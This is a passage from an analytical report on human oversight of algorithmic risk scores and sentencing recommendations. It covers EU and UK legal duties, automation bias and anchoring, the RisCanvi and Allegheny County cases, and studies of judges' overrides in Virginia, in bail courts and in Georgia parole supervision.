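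Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case, which would have come closer to an audit. She also complained that her court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked at the hearing how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. The majority did not adopt her requirement. It upheld the sentence because it accepted that COMPAS had made no difference, even though the sentencing judge had not known of the warnings the majority now considered necessary. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

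### European and British duties

European law puts more emphasis on the people who supervise a system. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk AI systems, including those that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Software that recommends a sentence for a named offender fits this description.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III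 were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an audit. A court could comply without asking judges for provisional sentences, and the Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. Article 86 gives someone affected by a high-risk system a right to a clear explanation of the part it played in the decision. A burglar might learn from this explanation that his record weighed heavily against him, but he would still need to see the form to discover that one conviction had been counted twice.

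The Law Enforcement Directive separately covers the work of criminal courts in prosecuting and punishing offences. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless legislation authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The best-known rule on such decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to this work.

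In the UK, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 plays a similar role. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Part 3's rules on automated decisions and defined a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. If such a decision is significant, the person affected must be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

| Rule | Does it bind a criminal court? |
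|---|---|
| *State v Loomis* | Yes, in Wisconsin |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | It binds the maker of the system, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, when an EU court uses a high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, not when the court sentences an offender |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Yes, through each EU country's legislation |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, Part 3 | Yes |

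The rules on automated decisions will seldom stop a court from using sentencing software, because a judge who hears the case and then chooses a sentence is clearly involved in the decision. If a judge approves every recommendation after a glance, her signature alone shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but an outsider would struggle to prove that she did nothing more than sign. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That case concerned the GDPR, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to a judge who relies heavily on a recommendation.

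An older requirement, that personal data be accurate, is more useful to the burglar. The Law Enforcement Directive and Part 3 of the UK Act both require authorities to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct mistakes. The duplicate conviction breaches that duty even if the judge reviews the recommendation carefully. But data protection regulators can't supervise courts acting judicially, so he would normally have to raise the mistake with the sentencing court or on appeal.

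## Why reviewers approve recommendations they should question

The judge in the burglary case could have approved the 27 months without checking the court record. She might have trusted the software too much, or let its number change her view of what the burglary deserved. She might also have had no time to open the record, or have feared criticism if she cut the sentence and the man burgled another house. A remedy for one of these causes may not address the others.

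### Four causes of rubber-stamping

Automation bias makes a reviewer overlook evidence she could have used. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the software raised no alarm. The judge would make this error if the courier's file mentioned the threat to his family and she still approved the unflagged ten months. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as the judge would if she imposed 27 months on the burglar with the correct record in the file.

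Anchoring can affect a judge who doesn't trust the software at all. Suppose she would have imposed *p* months unaided, the software recommends *r*, and she unknowingly gives the recommendation a weight *w*. Her sentence is then:

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wr*

If a judge would have chosen 15 months on her own but gives a quarter of the weight to a recommendation of 27 months, she imposes 18. The court's statistics show a lenient override of nine months, although the mistaken recommendation has added three months to the sentence. Anchoring can therefore affect a sentence even when the judge overrides the recommendation. It can also prevent an override, because a judge whose own figure has moved towards the recommendation may decide that the two are close enough.

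A reviewer who lacks time or information may approve a wrong recommendation even if she is not biased. If 97% of recommendations are sound and she cannot check the one in front of her, approving it is her best guess. The causes can also reinforce each other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on software.

A reviewer who fears blame may know that the recommendation is wrong and approve it anyway. Giving her more time or a clearer explanation wouldn't help. (Pressure from superiors, which matters in Chinese courts, can have the same effect.)

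| Cause | What the reviewer believes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The recommendation is right | She misses contradictions in papers she had time to read |
| Anchoring | Her sentence is her own | Her sentences rise and fall with an irrelevant number |
| Lack of time or information | The recommendation is probably right | She finds more errors when given longer or a fuller file |
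| Fear of blame | The recommendation is wrong | The sentence she passes differs from the one she wrote down privately |

### Experiments on anchors and advice

*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found that legal professionals' sentences moved towards arbitrary sentencing demands, including one set by a throw of dice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists this study among several experiments in which jurors or professional magistrates showed anchoring. The participants in such experiments read short written cases and did not sentence real defendants.

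A throw of dice contains no information about a crime, so judges should give it no weight. A recommendation based on a hundred similar cases does deserve some weight, particularly from a judge who rarely sees that kind of offence. The dice experiment is good evidence that numbers influence judges, but it can't show how much of a real recommendation's influence is unjustified.

*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) provides a better test because it uses real cases in Maryland where people had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. People made these mistakes by hand, but a judge who receives a wrong number from software is in much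 the same position.

Other experiments have tested advice about whether someone will reoffend. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) compared people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment with a control group who didn't. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw it made more accurate predictions, but the algorithm alone was still significantly more accurate, so they would have done better by copying it every time. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race, which an average improvement in accuracy would hide.

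In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that participants changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in 7% of cases. This figure can understate the advice's influence because it includes cases where the original prediction already matched the advice and didn't need to change. If three quarters of the original predictions matched, participants changed their minds in 7 of every 25 disagreements, or 28%. The 7% also doesn't show whether they changed the right predictions.

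Neither experiment gave participants power over a real defendant, so neither could reproduce a judge's fear of blame. Participants' knowledge may matter too. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) gave the same prediction tasks to ordinary online workers and to participants recruited for their background, and the second group was more accurate. In focus groups, professionals did not want a fully automated system, but they saw a use for algorithms in training, standardising decisions and double-checking difficult cases.

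### Why blame may discourage leniency

In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that Spanish officials follow risk software partly to protect their careers. An official who contradicts the software has to write a justification for superiors. If a prisoner then commits a crime on temporary release, the official alone takes the blame for ignoring an official calculation. If the official followed the software, the same crime looks like a failure of the protocol.

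These incentives don't treat harsh and lenient overrides alike. Suppose a judge wants to take six months off a recommended sentence, and there is a 20% chance that the offender will commit a serious crime in those six months. Let *J* be the value she places on correcting the sentence, *q* the chance of the crime and *B* the blame she would face for it. She will make the correction only if:

*J* > *qB*

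With *q* at 20%, fear of blame stops her from shortening the sentence whenever she cares more than five times as much about avoiding blame as about making the correction. If she wants to add six months instead, the offender will spend them in prison, where he can't commit a crime outside, and nobody will find out whether he would have. So even if recommendations were too harsh as often as too lenient, and judges noticed both equally well, lenient overrides would still be rarer than harsh ones.

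Appeals give judges a reason to avoid harsh sentences, because an offender can challenge an unexpectedly long one, as in *Denis*. How much this offsets the fear of blame probably depends on how often offenders appeal and whether a reversal embarrasses the judge as much as a crime reported in the newspapers.

The evidence for this asymmetry is mixed. Martínez Cristóbal works from legislation, audits and theories of bureaucracy, and doesn't measure how often officials approve a result they privately reject. The Maryland results fit the theory in one respect, since a judge who follows a mistakenly low recommendation can say the guidelines called for it. But judges there also discounted mistakenly high recommendations, a kind of departure that fear of blame should have discouraged.

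Having to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, and suggest that this matters for judges, who are highly visible and sometimes elected. A judge who must defend every sentence has a reason to check the recommendation, but if she has to answer only for departing from it, agreeing is safer.

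### Agreement in Catalan prisons

Critics who say reviewers rubber-stamp recommendations most readily cite figures from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff interview each prisoner, in principle every six months, and enter their findings on up to 43 risk factors. The software then rates risks such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high. The ratings inform decisions about temporary leave, transfers and parole.

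About 750 people worked with RisCanvi daily, and 100 of them were validators, who decided whether the rating fitted the information entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said that validators agreed with the software in "95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The Spanish magazine Telos repeats a figure from the newspaper La Vanguardia that staff had contradicted RisCanvi in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,870 times. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, concluded that people seem to accept the software's evaluation by default in most cases.

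A 95% agreement rate is right if 95% of the recommendations are sound and reviewers change the other 5%. Reviewers could also reach that rate by changing sound recommendations and approving unsound ones. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones changed | Sound ones changed | Agreement with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 50 | 0 | 95% |
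| Changes 50 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% |
| Changes only sound ones | 0 | 50 | 95% |

Agreement can also be high because the software gives nearly everyone the same rating. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, tested RisCanvi's formulas against what prisoners later did. The short version of the test that predicts who will break the terms of a sentence gave a high-risk rating to about 4% of the prisoners who complied and none of those who didn't. About 96% of its ratings were therefore low, so a validator who wrote "low" every time, without opening a file, would agree with it that often.

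Staff also supply the software's inputs. A psychologist who considers a prisoner dangerous may record the risk factors accordingly, so the rating already reflects her opinion. This could prevent some disagreements, so a high agreement rate might mean that the ratings follow the staff's opinions.

Comparing agreement with accuracy does not show how many bad ratings staff approve, because a prediction can fail even when the rating was sound. If one in ten people correctly rated as low risk reoffends, a validator could not have found a mistake by the software in the files of those who do. Catalan government sources told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's success rate is between 75% and 80%. If staff agree with 95% of ratings, it does not follow that they approve 15% to 20% that are wrong.

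The same caution applies to the audit's most alarming results. The full version of RisCanvi gave 81% of people who later reoffended a rating below high risk. Dribia Data Research attributes these misses largely to cut-offs that give priority to avoiding false alarms. A validator who left a future reoffender at medium risk may have applied those cut-offs correctly. The audit examined the formulas and didn't test whether staff corrected the ratings.

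The Catalan figures are still useful, because a low override rate limits how many errors the staff can have corrected. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the override rate for wrong ones and *f* the override rate for sound ones. The overall override rate is:

*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Staff in Catalonia overrode 3.2% of ratings. If every override corrected an error, the share of wrong ratings that staff corrected, *h*, would be 3.2% ÷ *e*, where *e* is the share of all ratings that were wrong. With 5% of ratings wrong, staff could have corrected at most 64% of them. With 10% wrong the maximum is 32%, and with 20% wrong it is 16%. The real figures would be lower if some overrides changed sound ratings. A critic therefore needs an independent estimate of *e* to establish rubber-stamping, and predictive accuracy doesn't provide one.

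A careful validator could spot some errors. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) presents alternative models built from 17,542 releases, a dataset about 17 times as large as RisCanvi's. In these models, progress in rehabilitation can only lower a prisoner's score, which the paper describes as overcoming a limitation of the existing tool. If a prisoner's rating rises after he improves his education and nothing else changes, a validator has good reason to question it, even without knowing whether he will reoffend.

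### A faulty score in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Pennsylvania let researchers compare how people treat wrong and correct scores. Since August 2016, staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home is 18 or more, the software marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation. Staff can decline to investigate such a call only with a supervisor's approval.

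For some time, the software miscalculated certain inputs, often treating them as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including the period before the tool came into use. They left out calls that the law required staff to investigate.

| Calls after the tool came into use | Share that staff investigated |
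|---|---|
| All calls marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, but the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score of 11 to 15 shown | About 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels (*h*) and 34% of all mandatory labels. Because the 34% includes the mistaken labels, the override rate for correct labels (*f*) was at most 34%, at least nine percentage points below *h*. Some families with a mistaken label probably did need a visit, so the 57% of mistaken labels that staff did not override is not a simple failure rate.

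Staff were better at recognising scores that were too low. When a call should have had a mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions support these overrides. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

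Overestimates made little difference to what staff did, except at the top of the scale. Fear of blame could explain this, because a neglected child whose case nobody investigated is a worse scandal than an unnecessary visit. The software fault could also explain it. When the software wrongly treated a family's history as zero, staff could see the actual history in the county's database, but an overestimate may have left no obvious clue.

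The staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but they chose different calls afterward, so they had not simply ignored it. They investigated 71% of calls whose recalculated score met the mandatory criterion, up from 58% before the tool. The score and the need for a supervisor's approval both applied to many of these calls, so the study can't separate their effects.

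De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still use the original data, had time to inspect them and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. They couldn't test these explanations because the study analysed past events rather than running an experiment. Some recalculated inputs also reflected later changes, such as a different person being identified as the perpetrator, so a few apparent errors may not have been errors at the time of the call. Even so, the study shows that people can resist wrong scores in real, serious decisions. A magistrate who has used sentencing software since her first day may lack the experience of deciding without it that may have helped these staff.

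### Do judges over-rely on software?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on predictive tools in bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They found that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that judges often override them. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that the tool's influence declined over time.

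The conclusion is reasonable for the courts that researchers have studied, nearly all of which are in the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi used targeted searches instead of trying to find every relevant study, and considered mainly English-language research from 2010 to 2025. They acknowledge that their selection may have affected the results, that high-quality studies cover only a few tools, and that more research is needed on how override behaviour changes over time.

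A high override rate doesn't prove that judges check the score either. A sentencing judge has to consider deterrence and retribution as well as risk, so she can accept a high risk score without examining it and still impose a short sentence. The Pennsylvania judges who ignored their risk instrument would also have missed any error in it.

We should expect prison validators to agree with RisCanvi more often, because it rates almost exactly what they have to assess. They also work for the administration that owns the software, and they don't hear two lawyers argue about the rating. A judge considering parole may also assume that the staff have already examined the rating. According to AlgorithmWatch, Catalan judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker, which makes the software's output very difficult for a prisoner to challenge. If the validators approved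 a rating without examining it, the judge would see what looked like a human assessment.

Like RisCanvi, software that recommends a number of months gives its user the same kind of answer the user has to reach. A judge can adopt a recommendation of ten months without further reasoning, but still has to decide what sentence should follow from a "high risk" score. Judges may therefore rely on recommended sentences more than the American evidence on risk scores suggests. But judges in Sabah and Sarawak reportedly followed such recommendations in only about a third of cases, though the recommendations may still have anchored their sentences in the rest.

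Judges take shortcuts with human advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with two factors best predicted the bail decisions of about three quarters of participants. Judges who depend on a prosecutor they trust might come to depend on software in the same way, but they may not yet trust the American tools enough to do so.

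### Better measures of rubber-stamping

A court can learn more by separately measuring the share of wrong recommendations a judge overrides (*h*) and the share of sound ones she overrides (*f*). A judge who overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of sound ones is telling the two apart. A second judge who overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 55% of the sound ones catches as many errors, but she rejects most recommendations whether or not they are sound. The difference *h* − *f* is 55 percentage points for the first judge and 5 for the second.

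To calculate either rate, the court must know which recommendations were wrong. It can identify data and calculation errors by rerunning the software with the correct inputs, as the researchers in Allegheny County did. It has no comparable test for whether a recommendation is just, so the rates will mostly measure how well judges catch mistakes like the duplicate conviction.

The time a judge spends on a recommendation is easier to measure, but only very short times are informative. If she approves a sentence 40 seconds after first opening a 30-page file, she can't have read it. Twenty minutes is weak evidence that she did, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. A court could also record which documents she opened, since a judge who never looks at the court record can't be comparing it with the form.

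The court can test its judges by planting errors, such as a duplicate conviction, in some of the files they review. If a judge finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. This is too imprecise to rank her against her colleagues. If all the judges together find 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, which is precise enough for the court to judge whether their review works as a safeguard.

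Courts should not plant errors in live cases, because a judge who missed one could send somebody to prison for too long. Closed cases are safer, as long as judges can't easily recognise them. The test files should include sound recommendations, ones that are too lenient or too harsh, and problems that no form would show, such as the threat to the courier's family. If the court plants only spelling mistakes and duplicate entries, its judges will get good at finding those.

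A court can also use closed cases to measure anchoring. Suppose it gives two groups of judges the same burglary file, with a software recommendation of 18 months for one group and 27 for the other. Every judge departs from the recommendation, and the groups impose 15 and 18 months on average. The nine-month difference in the recommendation has produced a three-month difference in the average sentence, so the weight *w* is a third. The override rate would be 100% in both groups and would not show this effect.

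### Judge Joe

*Justice by Algorithm*, a philosophical paper, compares two imaginary judges whose sentences are equally good. Judge Judy decides every sentence herself, while Judge Joe never uses his own judgment and always follows a program that is as good as Judy at choosing the appropriate sentence.

The paper argues that Joe's sentences still lack something valuable. It draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that punishment expresses a community's condemnation, which distinguishes a prison sentence from a parking fine. When Judy imposes a long sentence because the offender showed blatant disregard for public safety, she tells him and the public how wrong his conduct was. Joe may impose the same number of months, but he hasn't considered why they are appropriate. According to the paper, his sentences don't express condemnation because he is responsible only for his general policy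 of following the program, not for the content of each sentence.

One objection is that a court can condemn an offender even if the judge is thoughtless. A judge who imposes a mandatory minimum doesn't choose the sentence either, yet most people would still see it as condemnation, because Parliament chose it. The paper allows for a similar answer. It proposes a principle of "meaningful public control", which requires that people with standing to act for the political community remain morally responsible for every sentence. This permits some algorithms but limits how their designers may build them. A company's secret formula would presumably have difficulty meeting the requirement.

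Outside the thought experiment, Joe would worry even someone who values sentencing only for its effects on crime and who may not miss the condemnation. He approves everything, so he would also approve a planted error, and a court would need another way to discover that the program had deteriorated.

### Remedies

Writing a provisional sentence first, as the judge in the burglary case did, is the most direct remedy for anchoring. It also helps with automation bias, because the judge has to read the file before she sees the recommendation. The participants who changed only 7% of their predictions had made them before the advice arrived, which is consistent with the idea that committing first protects people. But there is no comparison with people who saw the advice from the start. Resisting advice is also harmful when the advice is good, as it would have been for Green and Chen's participants.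 A judge may become attached to a provisional sentence that she based on a misreading.

Requiring written reasons is promising mainly because there is evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. Under many proposals, including Chiao's, a judge would explain only her departures from the recommendation. If a departure takes 20 minutes to justify and agreement takes none, a busy judge has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the case. Staff in Allegheny County overrode a third of mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so an extra step doesn't always prevent overrides, but it may have deterred some justified ones. A court should therefore ask for reasons whether the judge follows the recommendation or departs from it. This would also answer part of the objection to Judge Joe, since a judge who explains why 14 months is appropriate has considered what the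 offender did.

Judges who must give reasons for agreeing with a recommendation can easily end up pasting the same paragraph into every file. The court could ask for case-specific reasons instead, such as the fact that most supports the recommendation and the fact that counts most against it. It could then plant errors in recommendations to check whether judges who write such reasons find more mistakes.

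Training on known errors should help judges who don't know what a faulty recommendation looks like, though the support for this is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest training people to use the original data, because the hotline staff already knew how to interpret that data. They also cite research in which people relied on an algorithm less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, so training could make judges too suspicious. Suppose they review all 10,000 recommendations in the earlier example, and training raises *h* from 50% to 70% and *f* from 2% to 10%. They would correct 60 more errors but change 776 more sound recommendations. The court should therefore include sound recommendations in the training files in realistic proportions, and measure both rates afterwards.

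Showing judges more of how the software works might help or harm their review. The hotline staff saw only a score, not the values behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing those values might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to stop consulting the original records. The Catalan auditors recommend a new model that would show how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's rating. Before adopting it, the prisons could have validators review closed files with planted errors, show the explanations to only half of the validators, and compare how many errors each group finds.

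These measures do little to reduce fear of blame. A provisional sentence would reveal that fear if judges regularly wrote down 12 months and then imposed the recommended 18. But a frightened judge may write down the safer number from the start, especially if she knows that somebody will compare the two. To reduce the fear itself, the court would have to change what happens after a release goes wrong, for example by giving the same scrutiny to cases in which judges followed the software and cases in which they departed from it.

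## Whether judges' overrides improve the outcome

Encouraging judges to override more recommendations helps only if their own decisions are better than the ones they reject. When a judge overrides a recommendation because of a data error, rerunning the software with corrected data can show whether the judge was right. But most overrides depend on the judge's opinion of the offender, so researchers usually look at whether the person later committed another crime. Four American studies are especially useful, one on sentencing, two on bail and one on parole supervision.

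### Two obstacles to measurement

Researchers can observe reoffending only in people who are free. If a judge imprisons a man whom the software rated as low risk, nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime if released. If she releases a man whom the software rated as high risk, any new crime will make her override look like a mistake. The records therefore contain plenty of evidence against lenient overrides and hardly any against harsh ones. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

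One response is to assume that prisoners would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. But the judge may have imprisoned them because of something the database omits, such as a threat they made in court. If so, they were more dangerous than their scores implied.

A better method is to compare judges who receive their cases at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 140 reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 170 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released and 100 more, then 30 of those 100 reoffended. The estimated risk of reoffending among people whom only the strict judge would detain is therefore 30%. This method can't estimate the risk for the 200 whom both would detain.

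The other obstacle, which researchers call the omitted payoff problem, is that judges have aims besides preventing crime. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old burglar is likely to reoffend and still shorten his sentence because his immaturity makes him less blameworthy. If he burgles another house, the override was less accurate than the software as a prediction, but it may still have been right in law, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The problem matters less for bail, where the judge's task is narrower. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges have several aims that are hard to measure, such as balancing retribution and mercy.

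Reoffending is hard to count even among people who are free. In Virginia, 12% to 16% of nonviolent offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing, but 33% to 40% were charged with one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that rearrest data magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting actual risk. If police detect half of one group's crimes and a third of another's, lenient overrides for the first group will look worse even if both groups offend equally often.

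### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison places, the state aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score to choose them. Courts scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. If someone scored below a cutoff, the scoring form recommended an alternative punishment, usually probation, though for someone facing prison it could also be a shorter term in jail. The judge could follow this advice or the ordinary guideline range, and had to give written reasons only for a sentence outside both.

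Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first tested whether the score affected sentences at all. They compared offenders just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The advice clearly had some influence, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases where the form recommended diversion and were harsher in the other 56%. They also diverted 16% of the offenders who scored above the cutoff, although the guidelines recommended jail or prison for all of them.

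Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) shows who benefited from these departures by comparing people with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The percentages below are approximate conversions of its estimates.

| Offender | Sentence compared with otherwise similar offenders |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
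| Black | 13% longer than for white offenders |

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges were using better information about risk than the score contained by building a second risk score from more data, including race. Controlling for this second score hardly changed any of the differences, so recorded risk doesn't explain why Black offenders received longer sentences. Judges may have known relevant facts that the records omit, but nothing in the data supports that explanation. Prosecutors share the responsibility, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with an agreed sentence.

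Judges' leniency towards young people conflicts most sharply with the tool. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. Judges nevertheless diverted offenders under 23 more often than older people with the same score. After the tool arrived, the chance that a young offender would go to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool. Much of this leniency was a mistake as a prediction of crime, but a judge who considers young people less culpable would make the same decisions again. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier research exaggerated how badly judges predict crime.

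Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after it came into use. They counted new felony convictions from the date of sentencing, so the count included people in prison. Neither reoffending nor the use of jail and prison fell. Reoffending should have fallen if judges had used the score to lock up the more dangerous offenders and release the safer ones. The published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

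One reason may be that the score predicted reoffending poorly, so judges lost little accuracy by ignoring it. Given one person who later reoffended and one who didn't, the score ranked the reoffender higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's own model, which used far more data, reached 59%.

However, overrides prevented the tool from reducing the number of people in prison. If judges had given a non-custodial sentence to every offender whom the form recommended for diversion, the share of eligible offenders going to jail or prison would have fallen by about 19 percentage points, according to the appendix. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that full compliance also led to slightly more reoffending in the published simulation. The simulation assumes that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so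 the true increase could be larger. Judges who overrode the form may therefore have prevented some crimes by imprisoning many people whom the legislature had hoped to divert. Whether this was an improvement depends on how many prison terms it is worth imposing to prevent one crime.

Stevenson and Doleac think the tool's influence declined over the years because judges did not find the scores useful. In a survey they cite, only half of Virginia judges always or almost always considered the results, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Because a tool's influence can fade, a court that evaluates new software after one year may overestimate its lasting influence.

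Sentences for rape fell by about 24% after Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, even though the tool could only raise the top of the guideline range for people with high scores. Several judges suggested to Stevenson and Doleac that this happened because a low score gives a judge a second opinion to point to if an offender commits another crime after a lenient sentence. If they are right, fear of blame had led judges to give some sentences that were longer than they thought necessary.

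### Two studies of bail

In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, judges followed about 70% of recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial's 1,891 cases, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results. Judges chose between a signature bond, which releases defendants on their promise to return, and a small or large cash bond. In a randomly chosen group of cases, they saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score. The rates of false positives and false negatives in those cases did not differ significantly from the rates in cases where judges saw no score, and this held across gender and race.

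Random assignment makes the selective labels problem much easier to handle. Suppose *N* defendants in each of two equal groups would reoffend if they received a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but on average it is the same for both groups. If 150 defendants without a score and 130 with one receive signature bonds and reoffend, the number of additional dangerous defendants that judges with the score identified is:

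(*N* − 130) − (*N* − 150) = 20

Because *N* cancels out, researchers can compare the two groups' errors without knowing what each detained person would have done.

The trial could still have missed a modest effect. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes the researchers measured. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly 4 percentage points either way.

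Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the score alone would have led to more mistakes than judges made without it, largely through unnecessary cash bonds. Judges who saw the score did about as well as judges who didn't, so their overrides, taken together, were probably better than the advice they rejected.

A study of another court, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. It used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the NBER, an American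 economics research organisation.

The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. Even a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall will make some good overrides. Angelova and colleagues report that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study included only 62 judges, so this group is about six people, and one or two of them may be in it by luck.

But the stronger judges also appear to have used more useful facts beyond the score than the weaker judges did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Angelova and colleagues collected details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses. Adding these details made a model better at predicting the stronger judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weaker judges' decisions. The stronger judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating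 circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct.

The two bail studies disagree partly because they compare judges with different algorithms. The same judge can look better when compared with a worse algorithm, so a 90% failure rate in one city is no reason to expect the same rate where the recommendations are worse.

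The omitted payoff problem may also explain some of the failures. If bail judges release teenagers out of mercy, as Stevenson and Doleac think is likely, those overrides will look random to a researcher who measures only misconduct. But bail law leaves less room for mercy than sentencing does, and mercy seems unlikely to explain why judges jail people for living in another state.

### Parole supervision in Georgia

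Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm gave each person a score from 1 to 10 and recommended a level of supervision, which was standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. Parole officers could choose a stricter or lighter level. Assamidanov and Powell concentrated on 8,352 people with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, next to a boundary between levels. Officers followed the algorithm in 6,157 of these cases, made 941 harsh overrides and made 1,254 lenient ones. (One table in the paper reverses the last two figures, but the averages for the whole sample fit these.)

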